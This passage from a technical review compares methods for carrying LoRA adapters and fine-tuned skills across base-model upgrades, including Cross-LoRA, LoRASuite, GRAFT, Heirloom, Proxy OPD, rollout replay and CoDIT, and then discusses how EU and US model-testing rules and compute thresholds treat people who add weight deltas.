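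Xia and colleagues describe the average relative gain from transferred adapters (0.848%) as close to the gain from direct training (0.976%). However, the scores in their table work out to gains of 0.67% and 1.32%. The moved adapters therefore delivered about half the benefit of direct training, and a gain this small is hard to distinguish from none.

### Matching layers and heads, then training briefly

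Cross-LoRA lacks an anchor, something known to mean the same in both models. Tokens can serve as one, because even models with different vocabularies have many tokens in common. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASuite*, used the embeddings of these shared tokens to work out how one model's features relate to the other's. With one row per shared token in each matrix, they look for the matrix M that best satisfies

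$$
E_{\text{old}}\,M\approx E_{\text{new}},\qquad M=E_{\text{old}}^{+}E_{\text{new}}
$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution. Two unrelated models would fit badly here, so unlike the alignment in Cross-LoRA, this one can fail. However, embeddings describe only the input to the first layer, and the matrix may fit deeper layers less well.

Vocabulary and width are two of six differences that LoRASuite handles. The others are the size of the feed-forward layers, the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the type of attention. To pair layers, it uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers respond to the same inputs. If X and Y hold the two layers' activity, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column, then

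$$
\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}
$$

The similarity score for two layers is 1 if they have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, even when their coordinates are rotated or their widths differ. Within each pair of layers, LoRASuite matches attention heads by cosine similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm. It then converts each head's update by multiplying it by weights from both base models, and trains the converted adapter on a small set of examples, about 100 in the mathematics tests.

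Li and colleagues tested upgrades within the MiniCPM, Yi and Qwen families. On mathematics, the converted and briefly trained adapter beat full retraining by an average of 1.4 points on MiniCPM and 6.6 on Qwen, while using 78% less time and 5.5 gigabytes less memory. These are the largest gains reported for any of these methods on language models, but it is unclear how much of them came from the old adapter. Conversion alone, which *LoRASuite* reports separately, helped on Yi but not on MiniCPM, where the score rose only during the brief training.

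The old adapter might still have been a better starting point than a new one, as harmful deltas were in the OLMo 2 experiments. LoRASuite consistently beats a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. But the listed settings for that new adapter on mathematics include 100 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate climbs from zero to its full value. With so few examples, the whole training would last only about 21 steps, so the learning rate would never get much above a fifth of the intended value. A new adapter also starts with B at zero, so its weights have to change more. Beating it under these conditions is weak evidence that the converted adapter kept any mathematical ability.

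The 6.6-point lead over full retraining is also suspicious, because a converted adapter tuned on 100 examples should not normally outperform one trained on the whole dataset. The retraining recipe may have suited Qwen badly. Chen and colleagues later applied their own version of the LoRASuite conversion to a Phi model upgrade, and the converted adapter scored lower than the new base model did without an adapter.

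### Matching by activity

Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, found the translation by running the same text through both models and comparing their activity. Their source is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the target is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a version that Alibaba trained further to handle images. For each place where an adapter takes its input, X_S holds the source's activity, with one row per token, and X_T holds the target's. The bridge is the matrix T that best turns the target's activity back into the source's:

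$$
X_T\,T\approx X_S,\qquad T=\big(X_T^{\top}X_T+\lambda I\big)^{-1}X_T^{\top}X_S
$$

This is ridge regression, ordinary least squares with a small term λI that keeps the solution stable. (This λ has nothing to do with the scaling factor of task arithmetic.) The adapter changes only on its input side:

$$
A'=A\,T^{\top},\qquad B'=B
$$

A case with two features shows how this works. Suppose the target holds the same information as the source, but in the opposite order and with one feature doubled, so that the source's (s₁, s₂) becomes (2s₂, s₁) in the target. Two tokens are enough to fit the bridge:

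$$
X_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
X_T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

With λ at zero, the formula gives

$$
T=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Let the old adapter have A = (3, 1). The bridged version is

$$
A'=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&3\end{pmatrix}
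$$

Now take a third token, which is (1, 1) in the source and therefore (2, 1) in the target.

| Adapter and model | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A on the source | 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 | 4 |
| A on the target, unchanged | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 7 |
| A′ on the target | 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 | 4 |

The bridge restores the original response to a token that was not used in the fitting. GRAFT sets λ to a thousandth of the average diagonal entry of X_TᵀX_T, which would change the last result from 4 to 3.99. In a real model the fit is worse, because the target has learned new features and a linear map can only approximate the relation between the two models.

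GRAFT leaves B unchanged, so the bridge corrects how strongly the adapter responds but not where it adds its output. If the target's output features were also arranged differently, B would add the right amount in the wrong places. Theseus, the rotation method from the previous section, translates both the input and output sides. GRAFT can leave the output side alone because Qwen2.5-VL descends from Qwen2.5 and has largely kept its arrangement of features. If the models had different widths, B would have the wrong number of rows and would need its own map.

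Dinh and colleagues fitted the bridges on 461 passages totaling 65,102 tokens. The two models share a tokenizer and have matching layers, so every token had an exact counterpart. They note that a Llama target would first need its tokens and layers matched to Qwen's, which they did not attempt. The same set of bridges can be used for every adapter moved between the same two models.

GRAFT uses the converted adapter as a starting point for further training, as in the repair method of Xu and colleagues. For each new task, it picks the most relevant of 28 public adapters by comparing written descriptions, converts it, and trains it on 1,200 to 3,000 labelled examples for eight passes, with the bridge fixed. It then multiplies the bridge into A to produce an ordinary adapter.

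On ten text classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, new adapters averaged 82.2% accuracy and GRAFT averaged 83.3%, a gain of 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 2.23). Much of the gain doesn't depend on the bridge. In the one task order for which Dinh and colleagues ran both versions, the old adapter after training reached 83.0% without the bridge and 83.7% with it.

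That difference of 0.66 points could easily be noise. Dinh and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They tested four task orders, and the first two differed only in where the image tasks were placed. Yet the gain on a test of Amazon review ratings was 5 points in one and −3 in the other. If an irrelevant change can shift the result on one task by eight points, it can shift an average over ten tasks by more than half a point.

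Differences in adapter size also weaken the comparison with new adapters. The new adapters always covered seven kinds of matrix, while on seven of the ten tasks the old ones covered only the four in the attention layers and had a quarter as many parameters. Those seven tasks showed the largest gains, averaging 2.1 points, compared with 0.7 on the two tasks where the coverage was equal. Dinh and colleagues correctly argue that extra capacity can't explain the improvement. But with so few training examples, a smaller adapter may do better, and they could have tested this by restricting a new adapter to the attention layers. They used that kind of control on the image tasks, where the old adapters came from the same base model and needed no bridge, and found a gain of 2.1 points.

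### Tests with little room for improvement

All four methods need the weights of both bases. They differ in what else they require and in how far apart the language models in their tests were:

| Method | Data for the transfer | Training | Most distant language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-X | None | Special training on the source | Two stages of TinyLlama |
| Cross-LoRA | None | None | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
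| LoRASuite | About 100 labelled examples (mathematics) | Brief, on the target | Models within one family |
| GRAFT | Text for both models, then 1,200 to 3,000 labelled examples | Eight passes on the target | Qwen2.5 and its image-reading version |

Only Cross-LoRA moved adapters between model families, and its results are the hardest to distinguish from no effect. The other three methods had some success, but between related base models, where earlier experiments had already transferred whole weight deltas by simple addition.

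The choice of tests makes the question harder to settle. Qwen2.5-3B answered 90.6% of the easy ARC questions without an adapter, and training one directly left the score at 90.6%, so this test can't show whether a skill transferred. Tool calling on Llama 3.1 was a much better test, because the 70B base did very badly on API-Bank without the old delta. For GRAFT, Dinh and colleagues report neither the target's accuracy with no adapter nor the converted adapter's accuracy before training, so readers can't separate what the old adapter contributed from what the model learned in eight passes over the new examples.

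Multiple-choice and classification tests also require very little output. The model only has to pick one of a few labels, so an adapter can improve the score by correcting a slight bias towards one of them. Nobody has tested any of the four methods on tool calls or on tasks with many rounds. The closest test is LoRASuite's mathematics problems, which require several steps of working within one reply.

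A useful experiment would take an adapter that makes a poor Qwen agent competent and convert it for an equally poor Llama model. It would then run both adapted models on the same long tasks, alongside a Llama model without the adapter and one trained directly. The experiment would also have to account for model families using different markers and formats for tool calls, a difference that no map between features can remove. Even a perfectly converted adapter might make Llama write calls in Qwen's format, which the software around a Llama agent would ignore until someone changed its parser.

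## Replacing a phone's model: carrying over behaviour when the weights do not fit

For about a year, Apple let app developers attach LoRA adapters to a base model that runs on the phone and that Apple could replace with any system update. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the framework that lets apps use the model, give it tools to call and fine-tune adapters for it. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers had to train a separate adapter for each version, using the toolkit and model files Apple released for it. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. It also tells developers to evaluate every adapter on every model version, including for safety.

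Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's model between mid-2025 and June 2026. One, in iOS 26.4 in February 2026, improved instruction following and tool calling, and Apple told developers to retest their prompts. Apple then dropped support for adapters as of OS 27, according to a reply in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on its forum. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, points developers to Core AI, which IT Brief UK reports lets them run their own models on the device. If an app comes with its own base model, a system update can't replace it, but users have to download a whole model instead of a 160-megabyte adapter.

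A developer who still has the training data can retrain an adapter after each update. A personal adapter, which the phone has trained on its owner's private choices, is harder to retrain because the phone may no longer have a record of those choices.

### When the old adapter does not load, or loads and does badly

Chen and colleagues studied this problem in November 2026, using public models in place of Apple's. In their main task, the model reads a film description and predicts which of 15 tags a particular user would choose. A vendor adapter, trained on other people's tags, provides the general skill. Further training on the user's own films turns it into a personal adapter. They tested 19 users from a public benchmark, with 92 to 251 films each.

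Two of the upgrades went from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, which has different layers, attention and vocabulary, so the old adapter can't load. The third, from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, kept the number of layers and the width but reorganised the attention heads. Some matrices therefore kept their shape, and Chen and colleagues copied the matching parts of the adapter. This changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

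They also tried to convert the adapter with LoRASuite, which maps an adapter through the weights of both models. Its released code doesn't support the two Phi models, so they wrote their own implementation from the published equations. The converted adapter scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new base without an adapter and about 7% for guessing.

To find the cause, they converted one user's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-3.5-mini itself. A sound conversion would return the same adapter, but accuracy fell by 25.8 points. For a model mapped to itself, the published formula for the attention matrices reduces to

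$$
\Delta W' = \Delta W\,W^{\top}W
$$

where ΔW is the adapter's change to the weights W. The result equals ΔW only if WᵀW leaves it unchanged, which is not generally true. With pseudo-inverses in place of the transposes, the adapter came back almost exactly. In the real upgrade, the published formula made the first layer's attention updates 610 times larger on average. The 8.9% is therefore evidence against one formula in one implementation, and it says little about converting adapters in general. In LoRASuite's own tests on Llama and Qwen models, conversion alone left the score within a point of the base without an adapter.

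A refresh avoids these obstacles because the adapter loads unchanged. But moving it from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6%, a loss of 7.2 points before rounding. Accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 users, and the new model got wrong 23% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly. The copied adapter still kept about half of the benefit of personalisation, and it beat the new base's own vendor adapter, which scored 44.5%.

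Retraining from the copied adapter ended 1.0 point lower than retraining from the vendor adapter, whereas harmful deltas were good starting points for further training in the OLMo 2 experiments. This may be because this refresh changed the model's position encoding (how it represents the order of tokens) as well as its weights.

### Using the old model as a teacher

Heirloom, the system that Chen and colleagues built, transfers the old model's answers instead of its weights. This is a form of distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an older model's outputs. The phone first runs the old personal model on a set of film descriptions and records the probability of each of the 15 tags. It then unloads that model, loads the new base with its vendor adapter, and trains the adapter to give similar probabilities. For each film, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

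$$
\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})=\sum_{\ell}p_{\text{old}}(\ell)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{new}}(\ell)}
$$

which is zero when the two models agree on every tag ℓ. The models can have different vocabularies because the comparison is between tags, not tokens. The full probabilities also contain more information than the chosen tag. If the old model gave "dark comedy" 0.5 and "violence" 0.4, the new one learns that the choice was close. Training on the top tag alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

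The phone can get the descriptions from three places. It may have stored descriptions of the films the user once tagged, without the tags. If not, the vendor can supply 512 public descriptions, or the new base model can generate 512. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
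| New base, vendor adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New base, retrained on the user's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Heirloom, stored films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Heirloom, public films | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Heirloom, generated films | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Stored films, non-personal teacher | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |

With stored films, Heirloom came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's tags in all three upgrades. The last row is a control that uses the same films and training, but its teacher is the old base with its vendor adapter, which had never learned the user's preferences. Accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's, so most of the benefit came from what the personal adapter had learned.

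The result for stored films is not very surprising, because the old adapter was trained on those films and often reproduces the user's tags. Although the phone has deleted the tags, the adapter has partly memorised them, so using these films is close to retraining with labels. Public and generated films are a stricter test of whether the preferences can move to the new base. With them, accuracy was 0.5 to 2.2 points below the old model's, compared with a loss of 12 to 15 points when starting again from the vendor adapter.

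A model that imitates its predecessor also copies its mistakes. On the two smaller upgrades, Heirloom made fewer correct answers wrong than retraining did, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones.

In two other tasks, the method's results depended on the amount of stored material and the kind of answer. For product ratings, each of 100 users had 450 training reviews. On the Qwen3-4B upgrade, Heirloom scored 72.9% with 128 reviews per user and 74.5% with all 450, while the old model scored 73.8% and retraining 75.1%. For news headlines, the old model wrote a headline for each stored article, and the new model trained on those headlines. On the same upgrade, the score, which measures word overlap with the user's own headlines from 0 to 100, went from 13.4 to 13.6, while retraining on the real headlines reached 14.6. A written headline evidently conveys less about the user than a full list of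 tag probabilities.

On a OnePlus 15 phone, the Qwen3-4B tagging upgrade took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery for a user with 83 stored films. Retraining with labels took about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery because it needed fewer passes over the data. With 512 public films, the upgrade took about two hours and an estimated 60% of the battery. The phone didn't have enough free memory for both base models at once, so Heirloom loads them one after the other. A vendor such as Apple would have to keep the old base model on the phone until it had finished labelling the films.

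### Trans-LoRA

An earlier method, Trans-LoRA (Wang and colleagues, 2024), used synthetic data to move adapters between models. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a model writes new task inputs from five real examples. A discriminator, which is a classifier trained to tell real inputs from synthetic ones, keeps the new inputs that look real. The old model's answers to these inputs become the training data for a new adapter.

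Chen and colleagues tested Trans-LoRA's filtering step inside Heirloom, using it to choose 512 of 2,048 generated film descriptions. Filtering changed accuracy by 0.0 to 0.6 points compared with unfiltered descriptions, too little to distinguish from noise. They didn't reproduce the rest of Trans-LoRA, so this doesn't test the whole method. On two of the three upgrades, the discriminator separated real descriptions from generated ones almost perfectly. The filter may have made little difference because even the best generated descriptions were easy to recognise as synthetic.

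### Proxy OPD: transferring the shift in probabilities

If the new base is better than the old model, imitation can hold it back. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, transfer only the difference that training made to the old model's output probabilities. This resembles adding a delta, with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the weights:

$$
\log p_{\text{new agent}}=\log p_{\text{new base}}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\log p_{\text{old agent}}-\log p_{\text{old base}}\big)+\text{constant}
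$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger λ makes the transfer weaker. (Dividing by λ here has the opposite effect to multiplying by it in task arithmetic.) Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, one that starts a check of the working and one that gives the answer at once:

| Next token | Old base | Old model after reinforcement learning | New base | Target of ordinary distillation | Target of Proxy OPD, λ = 1 |
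|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the old model's probability of checking, from 0.2 to 0.4. The new base already checks with probability 0.5, so ordinary distillation from the old model would make it check less often. Proxy OPD instead takes the ratios by which reinforcement learning changed the old model's probabilities, 2 for checking and 0.75 for not checking. It multiplies the new base's probabilities by these ratios and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the probability of checking to about 0.73.

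The new model writes its own answers, and both old models compute the probability they would have given each token. Training favours tokens that reinforcement learning had made more likely and penalises moving away from the new base. The procedure needs no rewards or checker. OPD stands for on-policy distillation, which means the new model learns from text it wrote itself.

Fu and colleagues tested a change of generation, with Qwen2.5-7B as the old base and Qwen3-8B as the target. The trained version of the old base was Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a mathematics model that another group had derived from it. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem.

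| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after its own reinforcement learning | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after ordinary distillation from Skywork | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after Proxy OPD | 52.5 |

The new model outperformed both its teacher and the version of itself trained directly with reinforcement learning. That makes this the best published result for moving a reasoning skill between generations, but the set-up favoured it in two ways. First, the Skywork model had been through several kinds of training on several datasets, while the direct reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B lasted only 400 steps on one dataset. Second, Fu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off, so some of the gain may come from restoring a skill that Alibaba had already trained into the model.

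In another experiment, Fu and colleagues measured how well an old model's shift predicts the effect of training the new one. They trained Qwen3-8B directly by reinforcement learning and recorded how its token probabilities changed. For a typical answer, those changes had a correlation of 0.64 with the shift from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.47 for the signal that ordinary distillation uses. The two models' shifts therefore have much in common, even though their weights can't be added together.

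They measured compute for a move from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B, on eight A100 chips:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the 8B model, 400 steps | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning on the 4B model, 500 steps | 193 |
| Reinforcement learning on the 4B model, 1,200 steps | 459 |
| Transfer to one 8B model | 25 |

If the old model has already been fine-tuned, the transfer takes about 15% of the time of direct training. Otherwise, the method saves time only when that fine-tuning is reused for several targets. With the 500-step run, it saves time overall from the second target onward, but the transferred skill is weaker than direct training would give. With the 1,200-step run, it saves time from the fourth target onward, and the quality is slightly better than with direct training. Fu and colleagues do not report how many hours the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 took.

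Unlike Heirloom, Proxy OPD requires the old and new models to share a vocabulary, because it compares the probabilities of individual tokens. It worked between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but without further alignment it would fail on the upgrade to Qwen3.5. An older technique, Proxy-Tuning (Liu and colleagues, 2024), makes the same kind of adjustment while the model is running, without training its weights, but the user would have to run three models at once.

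### Replaying archived attempts

Reinforcement learning also produces transcripts of the model's attempts (rollouts), which developers usually discard after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* tests whether the transcripts alone are enough to reproduce the result of the training.

Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved attempts doesn't work. On a mathematics test, accuracy fell to nearly zero within 100 steps. Let π be the model that wrote the attempts, π⁺ the distribution of its successful attempts, and π̂ the model that now trains on them. For a given problem, the update increases a quantity proportional to

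$$
-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)
$$

The first term pulls π̂ towards the successful attempts, and the second pushes it away from the model that generated them. The push is zero when the two models are identical, but any small difference between them makes the push nonzero, which then increases the difference.

The researchers used ordinary supervised training to teach the original base model to reproduce every attempt saved from the reinforcement learning run, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. The resulting model closely followed the original run's learning curve. Often, training on the last batch alone was enough. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the untrained base was on average 71.9 points behind the model trained by reinforcement learning. After repeated training on the final 4,096 of about four million attempts,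 it was 0.9 points behind. Since correct and incorrect attempts counted equally, the useful information must lie in how the model generally writes late in the reinforcement learning run.

One experiment compares this method with weight arithmetic. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and another on the puzzles, then combined the two skills in different ways.

| Model | MATH-500 | Knights and Knaves |
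|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 70.8 | 3.4 |
| Puzzle specialist | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Deltas combined by task arithmetic | 70.4 | 54.3 |
| Deltas combined by TIES-Merging, which reduces conflicts between them | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| Base trained on the last batch from each specialist | 70.8 | 68.3 |

Both specialists came from the same base, the setting that suits deltas best, and the transcripts still preserved the puzzle skill better.

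The evidence for moving a skill to a different model is more limited. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the attempts of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared it with a copy trained on fresh answers from the final 1.7B model. Results on two mathematics tests were close, even when the 0.6B model saw only the last batch of attempts. On two harder tests, the model trained on only that batch fell behind when the models had many tries at each problem. Both models are from the same generation and the target is the smaller one, so this doesn't test an upgrade. However, the method doesn't require matching layers or vocabularies.

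The original run had 1,000 updates, each on 4,096 new attempts. Replaying its last mathematics batch takes 200 updates and no new attempts. Replaying therefore saves the most when attempts are slow to produce, though the study doesn't report the saving in chip-hours.

### CoDIT: a chat vector written out as text

An archive of attempts exists only if the developer kept one. The weights before and after post-training are often public, and Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use them to generate training text. Their method, CoDIT, compares the probabilities that the two versions give each possible next token v and chooses the token with the highest score:

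$$
s(v)=\log p_{\text{post-trained}}(v)-\log p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)
$$

This favours tokens that post-training made more likely over those that both versions would have written anyway. A limit keeps out nonsense by excluding tokens that the post-trained model considers much less likely than its first choice. With a limit of one tenth, for example, the choice might look like this:

| Token | Post-trained | Pretrained | Ratio | Outcome |
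|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Allowed |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | Chosen |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | Excluded, because 0.001 is below 0.05 |

The link to the chat vector comes from a first-order approximation. If τ is the chat vector and post-training changed the weights only slightly, then

$$
s(v)\approx\tau^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)
$$

so CoDIT tends to choose tokens that would push the weights in the direction of the chat vector if the pretrained model trained on them. Another model, of any size or architecture, can then train on the finished text.

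Ichinose and colleagues used three teachers from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to answer about 250,000 user requests, then trained three pretrained students from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the answers. On WildBench, which uses another model to judge answers to real requests, training on CoDIT answers beat training on the teacher's ordinary answers in all nine teacher-student pairings, by 3.6 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, with its score rising from 48.3 to 54.1 with the Gemma teacher. On MT-Bench, a smaller test of two-turn conversations, the average gain was under a point, and CoDIT did worse in four of the nine pairings.

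Training on CoDIT text reproduces the chat vector only loosely. Ichinose and colleagues trained the pretrained OLMo 3 on CoDIT answers from its post-trained version. The resulting weight change had a cosine similarity of 0.149 with the real chat vector, compared with 0.132 for ordinary answers. Both similarities are low, so a student can learn to follow instructions from this text without its weights moving in nearly the same direction as the chat vector.

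CoDIT has to run two models for every token, which roughly doubles the compute needed to generate the answers when both are the same size. The answers can be reused, so they need to be generated only once, but each new base then needs supervised training on all 250,000 examples. Ichinose and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were harmful, and they leave reasoning, longer conversations and safety to later work.

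### From a label to a long task

The old model can label a film description in one pass because the description is a complete input. In an agentic task, everything after the user's request depends on what the agent does and what its tools return, so a phone that had stored only the request would have to run the old agent through the whole task again. If the task was to book a train ticket, the old agent might book a second one. To avoid this, the phone would need a simulated booking service, like the simulated services that Tang and colleagues used to train their skill vector.

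Time also becomes a problem. Beam's training attempts took a median of about 12 minutes each, so 512 attempts made one after another would take more than four days.

The methods also differ in which model's mistakes the new model learns from. Old transcripts show situations that the old agent got into. The new model will make different errors, perhaps a malformed tool call in the third round, and the transcripts may contain no example of recovering from them. Proxy OPD avoids this gap by training on the new model's own runs, but it needs working tools throughout training, and both old models must process every run in full, even runs longer than their input limits. CoDIT could exaggerate any changes that post-training made to an agent's tool calls, including formatting quirks that the new model's software may not accept.

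None of these methods has been tested with tools over many rounds. Fu and colleagues tested Proxy OPD on mathematics, programming problems and instruction following. Sandha and colleagues provide related evidence for transcripts, having trained a Nemotron adapter on a stronger model's successful runs. Text can therefore carry some agentic skill between models with different weights. However, the Nemotron model could already complete most of the test tasks, and a base model that can barely use tools would probably need many more runs.

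## What testing each release would and would not catch

If a regulator tested every open-weight base model as its developer published it and approved the tool-like ones, the test would catch any skill already in the weights, including tool use taught before post-training. It would miss whatever users can add afterwards, such as the tool calling that the Llama 3.1 base gained from an old delta.

No law in force in the European Union or the United States sets up such a scheme, though several laws and proposals contain parts of it.

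### The nearest laws and proposals

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers don't need the Commission's approval to publish a model. However, if a model poses "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, its developer must notify the Commission and run their own evaluations. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

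The United States relies on voluntary testing. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may submit frontier models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* compares this with Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill that would require companies to give federal testers access but not to get their approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar proposal, in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Another bill with a testing requirement, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in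 Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026).

The government and developers have at times gone further than the law requires. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model broadly after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress described this as formalizing government approval of frontier releases. But OpenAI hosts GPT-5.6 and keeps its weights, so outsiders can't add a delta to it. An approved hosted model is therefore much closer to what people will use than approved downloadable weights are.

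The idea of treating tool-like AI as a separate legal category comes mainly from advocates. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed rules that become stricter as a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A base model that can't pursue a task would presumably fall into a lighter category under such rules, but adding the weight differences from another model's agentic fine-tuning could take it out of that category without any new training. The American tests instead cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

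### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who adds a delta to another developer's model is modifying it. Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2025), a modifier takes on the duties of a model's provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate that compute should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

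A modifier above the threshold must document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks. These duties apply to people who place a model on the market, so on a plain reading, somebody who adds a delta and runs the result privately would have none of them.

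The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first, and its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning. The guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The one-third threshold seems to have survived the AI Act changes that took effect in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines and narrower definitions among those changes, but nothing about modifiers. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That review probably concerns the Act's own thresholds, since the one-third figure appears only in guidelines.

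### How much compute an addition uses

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how far below the threshold an addition falls. It has 284 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, according to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* page puts the pretraining of the V4 family at more than 32 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token:

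$$
6\times(13\times10^{9})\times(32\times10^{12})\approx2.5\times10^{24}
$$

A third of that is about 8.3 × 10²³ operations. Moving a delta takes one subtraction and one addition for each stored weight:

$$
2\times(284\times10^{9})\approx5.7\times10^{11}
$$

The threshold is about 1.5 trillion times higher. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active weight per token, so the whole transfer takes about as much arithmetic as generating 22 tokens.

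The compute criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that adding a weight difference from another model had significantly changed a model's capabilities. That decision would fit the general test in the guidelines but would be harder to reconcile with the FAQ, under which modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

### Should the delta's original training count?

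The Commission chose compute because it expects a modification that uses so much of it to change a model significantly. Moving a delta can make such a change without using that much compute. Counting the training that produced the delta would make compute a sign of significant change again. The guidelines set a partial precedent by counting the compute that trained merged weights towards the new model's cumulative total. They don't discuss deltas or explain whether this rule also applies to the modifier's one-third threshold.

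For most deltas the answer would make no difference, because ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the compute of pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning could be an exception. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and later collected more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If the average attempt was 50,000 tokens long, which is a guess, and Reflection trained on all of them, it trained on about 5 trillion more tokens, using about 21% of the pretraining compute. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines also count the compute used to generate private training data, which would raise the share to about 28%. At 60,000 tokens per attempt, that share would exceed one third.

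If the merging rule applied in full, even small deltas would pass the threshold, because the count would cover everything used to train the two models behind a delta, including the old base's pretraining. A hobbyist who added a public chat vector to a model of similar size and published the result would then become a provider.

One practical objection is that people who download a delta often can't know how much compute went into it. Another is that the guidelines exclude the parent model's training compute when a model is distilled, so the compute behind a skill would count if the skill were transferred as weights but not if it were transferred as text.

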